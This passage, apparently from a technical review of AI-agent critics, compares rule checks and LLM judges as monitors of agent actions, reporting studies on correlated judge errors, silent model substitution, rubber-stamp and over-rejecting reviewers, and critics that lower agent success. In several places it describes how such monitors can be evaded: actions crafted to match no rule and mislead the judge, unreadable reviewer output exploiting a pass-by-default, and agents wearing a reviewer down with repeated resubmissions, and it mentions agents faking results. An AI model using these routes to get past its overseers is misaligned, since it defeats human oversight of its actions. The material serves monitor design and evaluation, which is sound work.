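| Joint misses expected from multiplication | 7.9 of 560 | 6.2 of 560 |
| Joint misses observed | 7 of 560 (1.25%) | 29 of 560 (5.18%) |
| n_mult | ln 0.0125 / ln 0.1188 = 2.06 | ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 = 1.32 |
| Floor | 1.06 | 1.00 |

These counts also give m_L, the reviewer's miss rate on bad actions that the first check let through. Opus missed seven of the 75 bad actions that the rules missed, or 9%, which is close to its overall miss rate of 10.5%. But it missed 29 of the 59 that Haiku missed, or 49%.

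The other pairs followed the same pattern:

| | Rules and one judge (4 pairs) | Two judges (6 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation, lenient count | 0.002 (−0.038 to 0.041) | 0.342 (0.146 to 0.604) |
| Median correlation, strict count | 0.014 (−0.025 to 0.051) | 0.430 (0.328 to 0.603) |
| Pairs with a statistically significant correlation | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| n_mult, lenient count | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.21 to 1.57 |
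| n_mult, strict count | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.22 to 1.44 |

Even all four judges together scored only 1.65 on the strict count.

Overlap in false rejections is an advantage, because when both stages block the same good action, the task loses one action instead of two. Yang found some overlap between the rules and a fifth judge, from DeepSeek. The rules and this judge each raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions. Six were the same, so together they affected 28 actions instead of 34. The other four judges shared at most one false alarm with the rules.

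### Adding rules or a fourth judge

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) explains that with three or more layers, correlations between pairs cannot determine how often all the layers miss the same action. Measuring that requires counting those shared misses directly.

On the strict count, the three Anthropic judges all missed the same 32 actions. The rules caught 28 of these, and GPT-5.5 caught 13. On the lenient count, the three judges all missed the same 26 actions. The rules caught 22 of these, and GPT-5.5 caught 21.

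Yang repeated this comparison for every group of three judges and added up the results, counting an action once for each group that missed it. On the strict count, the rules added 86 catches and a fourth judge added 22. On the lenient count, the rules added 31 and a fourth judge added 21. The gap is smaller on the lenient count because the groups that include GPT-5.5 had only five shared misses each to catch.

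A check's miss rate did not predict how many catches it would add. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's strict miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions, yet added nine catches on the strict count.

New rules reduce a critic's misses only if they cover actions that the LLM reviewer also misses. Afoud and Wu suggested writing rules for bad actions that the reviewer repeatedly catches. Such rules save model calls, but they won't stop many more bad actions if the reviewer was already reliably catching the ones they cover.

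### How far the result extends

On the external collection, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%. A check that misses half of all dangerous actions will let through about half of those the other check misses, even if their errors are independent. Rules with a judge beat two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons on the independent collection with the strict count, but in only one of 12 on the external collection.

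Yang also did not establish that the errors were independent. Before collecting the final judgements, Yang specified a test that a pair would pass if a miss by the rules changed the odds of a miss by the judge by less than a factor of two. None of the four rule-judge pairs passed after correction for multiple tests. Three had too few misses to pass even a more lenient version of the test, whether or not their errors were associated. All four passed a looser test that required a correlation below 0.3, but two judges whose errors were clearly related also passed it, so passing does not show independence.

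The small number of joint misses also makes n_mult imprecise. The 95% interval is 1.72 to 2.48 for the rules and Opus, and 1.16 to 1.49 for Haiku and Opus. The difference between the two kinds of pair is clearest when all three collections are combined. Within each collection, most or all of the intervals overlap.

Yang tested the rules and three judges on 558 risky shell scripts collected by another team, and each check missed most of them. On a scale where 0 means full overlap and 1 means independence, pairs of the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49 on the strict count, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the main study. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules' errors still overlapped less with a judge's than two judges' errors did with each other, but they were no longer close to independent.

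These figures describe fixed sets of actions. An attacker who knew the rules could write actions that match none of them and include text meant to mislead the judge. A high n_mult in the study is therefore not evidence of protection against such an attacker.

### Counting escalations as catches

GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The other judges escalated between 2 and 17, and the rules escalated 3. This made GPT-5.5's results depend heavily on how Yang counted escalations:

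| Result | Escalation counts as a catch | Escalation counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlation with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Catches it adds to the three Anthropic judges | 21 | 13 |
| n_mult for its pairs with those judges | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

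Yang says the choice reversed five conclusions, although some of these changed only in degree. In each case, the lenient count favoured GPT-5.5. It appeared to be by far the most accurate judge, and its errors appeared the most independent, mostly because it passed difficult decisions to someone else.

The right count depends on what the person does with an escalated action, and the study had no human reviewers. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let most dangerous commands through. People might be more careful with actions that a critic has marked as doubtful, but they may still miss some. A test of a critic should therefore report both counts and the number of escalations.

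### Unannounced changes of model

Yang requested Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was a log field that named the model. The substitution affected 79% of the dangerous actions in the external collection, 50% in the independent one and 32% in the internal one. Yang had planned to analyse only the batches answered by the more common version, but that would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions with a verdict from every check. The main results therefore combine both versions under the name Opus.

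On the lenient count, the correlation between the rules and Opus was 0.047 for actions that Opus 5 judged and −0.069 for those that Opus 4.8 judged, so the substitution did not cause the low correlation.

Yang does not infer a cause. One possibility is a safety measure that Anthropic describes in its help pages. Automated checks examine everything Opus 5 reads, and some requests then go to a less capable model. Commands written to look like attacks could plausibly trigger those checks. If so, a critic for dangerous actions might lose its stronger reviewer on the actions it most needs to catch.

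Changing the model version can greatly alter a reviewer's error rates. Yang reran the test with fixed versions, using Sonnet 4.6 instead of Sonnet 5. On the lenient count, misses fell from 95 to 21 of 560 dangerous actions, while false alarms rose from 4 to 76 of 379 harmless ones. The version may not explain the whole difference, because an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had 38 misses and only 6 false alarms, and the runs also differed in how the model received the actions. The overlap pattern was more stable. With fixed versions, rules and a judge scored 1.88 to 2.18 on the strict count, and two judges scored 1.20 to 1.37.

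Some model names are aliases that the provider can point to a new version at any time. When Yang requested `deepseek-chat`, `deepseek-v4-flash` answered all 1,638 calls. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of the versions behind their aliases.

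A critic should therefore request a fixed version and log which model answers each call. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows how to read the model's name from the response. This is more reliable than looking for a notice of the switch because, according to Anthropic's billing guide, later turns in a conversation that has already triggered a fallback can go straight to the second model without a notice. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records both the requested model and the one that answered.

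The logged model name may be wrong if the seller is untrustworthy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers of model access and found that some of their endpoints behaved like a different model from the one advertised.

### Shared errors among other LLM judges

Other studies have also found that LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

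Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, close to Yang's medians. Nine judges with that correlation provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

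The two studies differ on how much shared difficulty explains. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall from independent voting to shared difficulty, or 13.5% with a finer measure. Yang's estimates of its share in the judges' excess joint misses range from 31.8% to 61.8%. These percentages are shares of different quantities, and the studies also measured difficulty differently. Kohli used disagreement among 100 people, while Yang used the errors of other automated checks. Questions that are easy for people can still mislead most models, which would lower Kohli's figure.

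*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of three agents that sort cases by urgency, whose joint error rate was 3.53 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. For Haiku and Opus in Yang's study, the ratio was about 4.7.

Choosing a judge from another company or model family seems to help little. Yang's DeepSeek judge scored only 1.26 to 1.34 on the strict count when paired with each of the other four judges. In Kohli's study, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors also came from different families, Gemma and Qwen.

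Gorbett and colleagues explain why even a real drop in the correlation between two models' errors may not reduce their shared errors much. They tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9% despite a lower correlation. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest was the overlap expected even if the models erred independently. A more accurate second judge can therefore help more than one from a different family.

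Judges can also fail together because they read the same false evidence. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that when payment checks were attacked, only the monitors that read the tampered source reliably approved the fraud. This is a reason to give judges different sources.

### No evidence yet for redundancy or complexity

Yang measured dangerous actions. Nothing in the study shows that rules and LLM reviewers also miss different redundant or needlessly complicated ones.

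The overlap in misses could be much larger for redundant actions. Code is good at finding exact repeats, which are probably also the easiest cases for a model. In *CARE-PO*, a coded test for near-duplicates flagged only about three calls that the LLM judge had not also labelled redundant, though the study had no independent labels. If this pattern is typical, rules would save model calls but catch almost nothing that the reviewer misses.

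When checking complexity, however, rules and LLM reviewers may make different mistakes, because a ten-step cap and an LLM reviewer that weighs costs against benefits use different information. No study described here has measured this.

The shop could measure the overlap by giving both stages the same set of redundant proposals, including those the rules reject. With 100 proposals and a 10% miss rate at each stage, both stages would miss about one proposal if their errors were independent and ten if their errors overlapped completely. That is enough to tell the two extremes apart, but the shop would need many more proposals to measure anything in between. Even Yang's 560 dangerous actions were too few to establish independence.

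## How an LLM reviewer gives wrong verdicts

A reviewer with a 10% miss rate may overlook one kind of action every time, or its verdicts may vary at random. These faults need different remedies, and the logs often show which one is present.

| Failure | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|
| Approving nearly everything | The approval rate stays near 100%, even on test proposals known to be bad |
| Rejecting nearly everything | Tasks run out of attempts, and the same objection recurs whatever the proposer changes |
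| Different verdicts on the same input | Replaying a logged prompt gives another verdict |
| A right verdict for a wrong reason | The reason names a step, component or error that does not exist |
| Preference for its own model's work | Equally good proposals pass less often when a person or another model wrote them |
| Wearing down over repeated drafts | Approvals become more common with each attempt, and a reviewer without the history rejects the same draft |
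| Missing or malformed verdict | Timeouts, parse errors, or a default value where a verdict should be |

In the measured cases below, reviewers judged whether plans, proofs and scientific results were correct, not whether they were redundant or too complicated.

### Approving nearly everything

Many bad proposals leave no trace in the record, so a reviewer whose prompt treats a clean record as sufficient will approve them. Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, ran such a reviewer on two scientific workflows, inside a controller that decides which results people may use. One workflow computes averages and a ranking from a published table about software that finds genetic variants, and the other simulates an epidemic. In each, a shared first step feeds two branches that produce one result each.

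The researchers ran 60 test cases, 40 of them with an injected fault, and compared several ways of deciding whether to release the 120 results:

| Controller | Optional checks run | Invalid results released | Valid results delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole workflow at the first failed check | All | 0 | 48 |
| Stop only the affected branch | All | 0 | 64 |
| Fixed rules | None | 37 | 83 |
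| Fixed rules and LLM | None | 37 | 83 |
| Fixed rules with every optional check | All | 0 | 112 |
| Risk-and-lineage gate | Some | 0 | 100 |
| Risk-and-lineage gate and LLM | Some | 0 | 84 to 100 |

The LLM was Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B or Mistral Small 3.2 24B. It reviewed each result before release and chose between possible repairs when the controller requested a correction. The three models approved all 846 results they reviewed, including 132 invalid ones, 44 for each model. All the invalid results occurred under the fixed rules. The controller released 37 of each model's 44 invalid results and replaced the other seven when a late correction arrived. Gemma delivered only 84 valid results under the risk gate. Since it approved every result, the shortfall must come from the repairs it chose.

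The gate uses a result's checks and its lineage (the record of the earlier versions that fed into it) to estimate the probability p that the result is invalid. The researchers set the loss at 150 for releasing an invalid result and 30 for failing to deliver a valid one. An invalid release incurs both losses, so releasing a result has an expected loss of 180p, while withholding it has a loss of 30. The gate therefore releases a result when p is below 30/180, or one in six.

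The drop from 37 invalid releases to none came from the optional checks. The fixed rules were supposed to run them whenever the error in a required check reached half the permitted tolerance, but it never did, so they ran none. With every optional check switched on, the same rules released nothing invalid, without an LLM or a risk estimate. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed rules were a weak baseline. The gate's contribution was to get the same result with 31% fewer optional checks. Choosing about the same number of checks at random let three invalid results through, but the difference between three and none is too small to show that the gate chose its checks well.

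The 846 approvals are weak evidence of the models' judgement. The controller consulted the reviewer only when a result had passed every required check, and the prompt told it to approve in that situation unless some evidence counted against approval. The researchers describe the reviewer as unable, by construction, to reject. In one case from the development set, the working copy of the table had two labels swapped, and the draft report named the wrong setting as the best. All seven steps passed their required checks, so a reviewer that read only those checks would have had no reason to reject the result.

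Such a reviewer can still look accurate. Its verdicts agreed with the truth 84.4% of the time, simply because 84.4% of the results were valid. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, exposes this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For a reviewer that always approves, chance agreement equals observed agreement, so κ is 0. It was exactly 0 here.

### Rejecting nearly everything

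With an earlier version of the prompt in the same study, the system released nothing in the pilot. The fixed rules never ran optional checks, the reviewer answered "uncertain" whenever an optional check had not run, and any answer other than "approve" blocked the release. After the researchers told the reviewer that a missing optional check was not in itself a reason for doubt, it approved everything, so neither prompt got it to distinguish good results from bad ones.

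The pilot reviewer required evidence that the workflow never supplied, much as the plan judge in *VReAct* required a guarantee that no plan could give. A reviewer can also reject good work because it makes mistakes when checking it. The best-known example comes from *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024). They had GPT-4 solve puzzles and check its own answers for up to 15 rounds, and compared its verdicts with those of a formal verifier.

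In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. Graph colouring means giving each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is a version with obscured names for the actions and objects. The last three columns give the share of 100 problems solved:

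| Task | False rejections | Misses | No critic | GPT-4 as critic | Coded verifier as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% | 5% | 3% | 36–38% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% | 16% | 2% | 34–38% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% | 40% | 55% | 60–87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% | 4% | 0% | 6–10% |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct answer. The system then kept revising until it ran out of rounds, usually ending with a worse answer than it started with. The coded verifier always recognized a correct answer, so comparing against its column shows how much the rejections lowered performance.

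Overall accuracy hides the problem. GPT-4 gave the right verdict on 72.4% of colourings, but 382 of the 500 colourings were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have scored 76.4%. On Mystery Blocksworld it scored 79.6%, and rejecting everything would have scored 79.4%. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 71.8% for ordinary Blocksworld, which doesn't fit its own error counts. Those imply 82.4%.)

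In the two Blocksworld rows, renaming the actions raised false rejections from 15.5% to 97.1%, even though it left the puzzle's logic unchanged. This may be because, as Stechly and colleagues argue, a model like GPT-4 works mostly by retrieving something similar from its training. If so, checking an answer is no easier for it than finding one. They concluded that systems should leave verification to external code.

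### The reply of December 2025

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) revisited Blocksworld with a more detailed critic prompt and reached the opposite conclusion.

| | Stechly and colleagues | Bohnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Form of the problems | Ordinary language | Formal planning language |
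| Solved without a critic | 40% | 49.8% |
| Solved with the model as its own critic | 55% | 85.5% |
| Solved with a majority of five critic verdicts | Not tested | 89.3% |
| Solved with a coded verifier as critic | 87% | 91.5% |

The self-critique also helped on a disguised version of the puzzle, raising success from 22.3% to 35.2%. Other models also improved on Blocksworld, with GPT-4o going from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%, but the much smaller Gemma 2 27B did not.

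The critic's prompt contained the formal definition of every permitted action. For each action in the plan, the model had to look up the preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state before moving on. The researchers measured what these instructions contributed by removing them one after another. They used 1,000 slightly harder problems, of which Gemini solved 55% to 56% at the first attempt:

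| Critic's prompt | Solved after up to ten rounds of criticism | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Without the definitions of the actions | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Also without the three steps for each action | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Also without the order to verify every action | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The loop ends as soon as the critic approves a plan, so the drop in calls means it approved sooner. With the shortest prompt, it evidently approved most of the wrong plans within a few rounds, and its criticism had almost no effect. The same model could therefore be a useful critic or approve nearly everything, depending on whether the prompt made it work through the plan.

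The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions do. Both found that self-critique helps on ordinary Blocksworld and that a coded verifier does better. The later study, by Bohnet and colleagues, used different models, a better critic prompt, and a formal notation and worked examples for the planner. Its ablation shows that the prompt matters a great deal for Gemini, but neither study gave GPT-4 the better prompt, and Gemma's result shows that the model matters too. The later study also did not test graph colouring or the Game of 24, where self-critique had made results worse. The kind of error also changed, with the later study's critic very rarely rejecting a correct plan and most frequently making the mistake of approving a wrong one.

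Current models are much better at planning than any of these, so the percentages are out of date. The method still matters for a two-stage critic because it depends on having something definite to check, such as a plan's preconditions, which a model can go through one at a time. A reviewer deciding whether an ensemble of three forecasting models is worth running has no such list. The closest equivalent is a prompt that makes the reviewer name the matching component, the expected gain and the evidence before it gives a verdict.

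### Different verdicts on the same input

An LLM chooses each word from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce "approve" once and "reject" the next time. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the model take the most probable word every time, but the output can still vary. Acharya and colleagues sent 16 prompts to their models six times each at temperature zero. The decisions stayed the same, but the wording varied because the server's stored computations depended on the order of earlier calls. The test was small, and stable decisions are easy to get when the right answer is nearly always "approve".

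The voting result from Blocksworld is better evidence of inconsistency. If the critic had always given the same verdict on the same plan, taking the majority of five verdicts would have changed nothing, but it raised success on the harder problems from 79.7% to 84.6%. Using two verdicts raised it to 84.5%. The researchers counted a tie as a rejection, so both verdicts had to be approvals, and the critic rejected some plans on the second review that it had approved on the first.

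An LLM's decisions are most likely to vary in borderline cases. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found this with Paimon, a system that runs simulations of atoms. Paimon's written procedure says to extend a simulation if a measure of fit falls below 0.97. In several of 30 full runs, the fit was slightly lower. The LLM in charge extended the simulation in three of them, reported the unconverged result with a warning in another three, and reported it without a warning in one. The researchers trace the variation partly to the instructions, which did not specify how to report an unconverged result. This LLM was managing the work, not reviewing it, but a reviewer has to apply thresholds in the same way, so any threshold that code can compute should be checked in the rule stage.

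Irrelevant details of the input can also change a verdict. Acharya and colleagues cite earlier research in which merely reordering the candidates was enough.

### A committee of critics

Paimon tries to make verdicts more reliable by using a committee. Two copies of GPT-5 read everything that an agent has done on a subtask, including its instructions, tool calls and outputs. Each votes "Pass", "Concern", "Reject" or "Malicious", where the last means that the agent knows it has failed and is faking a result. The votes combine as follows:

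| Votes | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Any "Malicious" | Fail |
| Any "Reject", or more than half "Concern" | Revise, with a summary of the objections |
| Anything else | Pass |

With two members, a single "Concern" is exactly half of the votes, so the work passes. One critic can stop the work only if it reports an error as certain rather than suspected.

Park and colleagues tested the committee on scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates how atoms move. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the scripts using annotated documentation, and the committee reviewed each one before it ran. For a simulation of heat conduction, the share of correct scripts rose from 72% without the committee to 95% with it. The usual error was a missing option in one command, which the committee spotted by comparing the script with the manual. For a harder simulation, in which copper settles on a surface, the share rose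 from 19% to 34%.

The researchers collected these scripts after the committee had approved them. Of the 100 approved scripts for each task, 66 were wrong in the copper task and five in the heat task. With the stronger GPT-5.4 in every role, 36% of the approved copper scripts were still wrong. These figures leave out the scripts that the committee rejected, so they are not miss rates, but they show that approval was weak evidence that a script was correct in the harder task. The most common fault in that task was breaking a rule that the manual gives on the page for a different command. The committee reads the agent's own history, so it may well have lacked the same information as the agent, and a second copy of the same model would not supply it.

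In a longer task, which computes how fast lithium ions move through a battery fluid, the committee reviewed simulation scripts before they ran and the other agents' finished work. At the final stage, where an analysis agent calculates the result, the share of runs that reported a wrong but plausible value (within a factor of two of the right one) fell from 17.8% to 7.5%. Of the 30 full runs, all with the committee in place, 22 had no errors, four had harmless ones, and four delivered a wrong or unconverged result without warning. At least one of those four results came from the managing model's final report, which the committee does not check.

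The committee also gives the agent extra attempts. The experiments didn't test the agent retrying without criticism, so they don't separate the value of the committee's judgement from the value of retrying.

### A right verdict for a wrong reason

A reviewer can reject a bad proposal for a false reason, and a count of correct verdicts would still include that rejection. When GPT-4 criticized wrong graph colourings, Stechly and colleagues found that it often cited connections that were not in the graph and colours that the points did not have, while missing the pair that clashed. In the planning tasks, it frequently misjudged whether an action's preconditions held.

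The proposer, however, acts on the reason. In Blocksworld, success reached 60% with a coded verifier that returned only "wrong" and 87% with one that named the first faulty step. The paper stresses that the amount of feedback made little difference, which is true of its other three tasks but not of Blocksworld. A false reason loses that benefit and may lead the proposer to change a part that was correct.

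A reviewer's verdict may also not follow from its own analysis. When GPT-4 checked Game of 24 expressions that all equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% as correct, so it must have rejected some that it had calculated correctly.

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for unsolved problems in mathematics in which one instance of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticizes it. On one problem in a competition called FirstProof, a critic accepted a proof that the human referees rejected because it relied on a technical claim that none of the cited papers proved. When the researchers asked the same model to judge the proof again, it partly identified the weak point but underestimated how serious it was, calling for only minor revisions. It asked for major revisions after seeing a human solution, and agreed that the central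 claim was unproved after reading the referees' reports.

An LLM reviewer checking for redundancy can give a plausible but wrong account of which step makes another redundant. For example, it might reject `unique_orders` because `load_orders` already removes repeats, when `clean_ids` is the step that removes them. The verdict is correct, but the log names the wrong step, which could mislead someone who later changes `clean_ids`. Code can check that `load_orders` exists, but not that it removes repeats.

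### Preference for its own model's work

Earlier research that Acharya and colleagues cite found that LLM judges tend to favour their own output, which is called self-enhancement bias. A plausible explanation is that the qualities that made a model choose a solution also make that solution look good when the model reviews it. This matters for a critic because many systems use the same model to propose and to review.

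A model can also repeat its own misunderstanding when it reviews. Schmitt and colleagues sent ProofCouncil's attempts at 30 open problems to the mathematicians who had posed them. Of the 21 attempts that received comments, two had correctly solved an easier problem than the one intended. Schmitt and colleagues note that the critic is unlikely to notice this mistake because it shares the author's reading of the question. No mathematician reported a false proof among the attempts that claimed to solve the stated problem. The critic was apparently better at finding errors in an argument than at questioning its purpose, which a reviewer of redundancy needs to do.

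A model doesn't always judge its own work leniently, though. GPT-4 rejected so many of its own correct graph colourings that self-critique cut its success rate from 16% to 2%. To check whether a reviewer favours or penalises proposals from the proposer's model, a tester can collect proposals of known quality from that model, other models and people, then compare approval rates by source, separately for good and bad proposals. If the reviewer approved good proposals less often when they came from other sources, it would be making extra false rejections, and if it approved bad proposals more often when they came from the proposer's model, it would be missing extra errors.

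### Wearing down over repeated drafts

A proposer that can revise gets several chances to pass. If a bad proposal has a 10% chance of passing each independent review, its chance of passing at least once is 27% over three reviews and 52% over seven. The critic in the Blocksworld experiments read each plan without seeing the earlier ones, but its wrong approvals still accumulated over the ten rounds because one wrong approval was enough to end the loop.

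Remembering earlier rounds can make an LLM reviewer's verdicts worse. ProofCouncil's critic normally keeps its conversation with the author so that it can follow how the proof develops. The system clears this memory every three rounds, and whenever the critic with memory accepts a proof, a fresh critic has to accept it too. On one FirstProof problem, the critic with memory accepted the draft at seven iterations, and a fresh critic rejected it each time. The referees later judged the submission incomplete, with some progress towards a solution, so the fresh critics were right.

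One likely cause of wrong verdicts is that a critic with memory compares each draft with its own earlier objections. Once the author has answered them all, the draft looks finished, even if it contains a gap the critic never raised. The author in ProofCouncil often spent many rounds patching one issue without getting closer to a full proof, which would produce such drafts.

This is one problem out of ten, so it shows the effect can happen but not how common it is. Fresh critics make mistakes too. If the system submitted the unsupported proof described above as a finished solution, a fresh critic must also have accepted it. On another problem, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, although the referees found it correct apart from minor revisions.

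In a data pipeline, an agent could wear down the reviewer by proposing `unique_orders`, then resubmitting it with a longer justification, and then again with a log message added. Each version answers the last objection, but none does anything that `clean_ids` doesn't. A reviewer that sees only the newest version and the existing components cannot mistake a well-answered objection for a useful step, but it also cannot see the earlier refusals, which would have shown that the agent keeps asking for the same thing.

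### Missing and malformed verdicts

An LLM reviewer may fail to return a usable verdict because it times out, exceeds its output limit, or produces text that code cannot read. How often this happens depends a good deal on the interface. Acharya and colleagues had the server restrict answers to a fixed JSON format where possible, and none of their 1,020 calls to the three open models failed. When they later repeated the experiment with two commercial models, every answer was again readable, but the provider rejected 45 of 342 calls to Grok 4.3 because of rate limits. All 45 succeeded when retried, though three needed the fifth and last permitted attempt.

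If retrying doesn't help, the critic needs a default.

**Passing the action** keeps the agent working, but it disables the LLM stage without anyone noticing. During an outage, the critic's miss rate rises to that of the rules alone, 40% in the example with 1,000 proposals. Anyone who can influence the reviewer's input can also get an action passed by making the reviewer's output unreadable.

**Blocking the action** prevents those misses but falsely rejects every good action that reaches the reviewer during a failure. Acharya and colleagues chose this default, so their system withholds the result whenever the reviewer hits an error. An outage then stops all work. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for one of the ten FirstProof problems because the connection to its model kept timing out.

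**Falling back to the rules** has the same result as passing the action, because in a two-stage critic the action has already passed them. In the study of scientific workflows, falling back to the fixed rules would have accepted the 37 invalid releases. The fallback only makes a difference if it uses a stricter set of rules kept for this purpose, such as one that allows reads and easily reversed changes and holds everything else. Its errors are then the errors of those stricter rules.

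If 2% of the 860 reviews in the example fail at random, the failures affect about 16 good actions and two bad ones. Passing them all lets through about one more bad action than a working reviewer would, while blocking them all stops about 15 more good ones. For redundancy and complexity, where one miss usually does little harm, passing is the better default for a single cheap call. The critic should hold a lasting change to the workflow until the reviewer works again, or escalate it if the task can't wait, because a wrongly approved step may run every night for years. Dangerous actions should not depend on this default, since the rule stage has to stop them before they reach any model.

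When code can't read a critic's verdict, the default should depend on what the agent will do next, because "no" is not always the cautious answer. In *SPIN*, the critic decides whether the agent can stop early. If the code can't read the critic's output, it looks for a JSON object between the first opening brace and the last closing one. If that also fails, it records "Not accomplished" and sets `can_answer_now` to false, so the agent carries on with its plan. This takes some extra tool calls but avoids an answer based on too little information. In a critic that approves actions, the same default would halt the agent.

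The log also has to show when a verdict is a default. One of SPIN's two published critic examples has the status "Not accomplished", and the accompanying text explains that the plan had targeted the wrong site. But the recorded rationale is an error message about a failure to parse the model's output. The plan did target the wrong site, but the critic had returned no readable judgement about it. Similarly, PROCTOR's default score of 3 out of 5 hid a broken prompt. Recording "no verdict" as a separate value, along with the action taken, keeps such cases out of the reviewer's error rates and makes an outage visible.

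## What wrong verdicts do to the task

A false rejection may lead the agent to make one extra attempt or to abandon a correct answer. A missed error may waste a few seconds of computing or ruin the result. Finding out which happens requires comparing whole runs with and without the critic.

### Rescued runs and broken runs

Suppose a share f of runs would fail without a critic. The critic rescues a share r of those runs and breaks a share d of the runs that would have succeeded. The success rate then changes by

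f·r − (1 − f)·d

Suppose 20% of runs fail without the critic. If the critic rescues a fraction r of those runs and breaks a fraction d of the successful ones, the success rate changes by 0.2r − 0.8d, so the critic helps only if r is more than four times d. For example, in 1,000 runs, a critic with r = 30% and d = 10% rescues 60 of the 200 failures but breaks 80 of the 800 successes, so the success rate falls from 80% to 78%.

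Setting the formula to zero gives the failure rate above which a critic helps:

f > d / (r + d)

For this critic, the threshold is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. If the agent fails half the time, the critic would rescue 150 runs and break 50, a gain of 10 points. A critic that helps a weak agent can therefore start doing harm when someone upgrades the agent's model.

The share d depends on both the false-rejection rate and how well the agent recovers from a rejection. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, the critic rejects 7.4% of good actions. If its errors are independent, it will block at least one good action in 79% of runs that contain 20 of them. For those runs, d could be anywhere from near zero, if the agent almost always recovers, to near 79%, if it rarely does. Similarly, catching a bad action rescues a run only if the agent then finds a better one.

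*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) reports counts for a policy that decides when an agent should refresh its view of its environment. In one test of 75 tasks, 30 failed without the policy. The policy rescued nine of those (r = 30%) and broke two of the 45 that had succeeded (d = 4.4%), raising the success rate from 60% to 69.3%. These values put the threshold at about 13%, well below the actual failure rate of 40%.

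### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict from an agent's latest step whether the run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it gave a random step from a failed run a higher failure score than a random step from a successful run 94% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the last action and let the agent retry, which resembles a rejection, or left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers tried each intervention with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities corrected for overconfidence. An agent could take up to 15 actions and receive up to three interventions per run.

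| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without critic | Success with critic, four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (questions that require tools) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
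| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA, using the raw probabilities to decide which actions to undo lowered MiniMax's average score by 26 points and left GLM's unchanged. Much of MiniMax's drop came from runs that ended without an answer, which rose from 3.3% to 46.1% of all runs.

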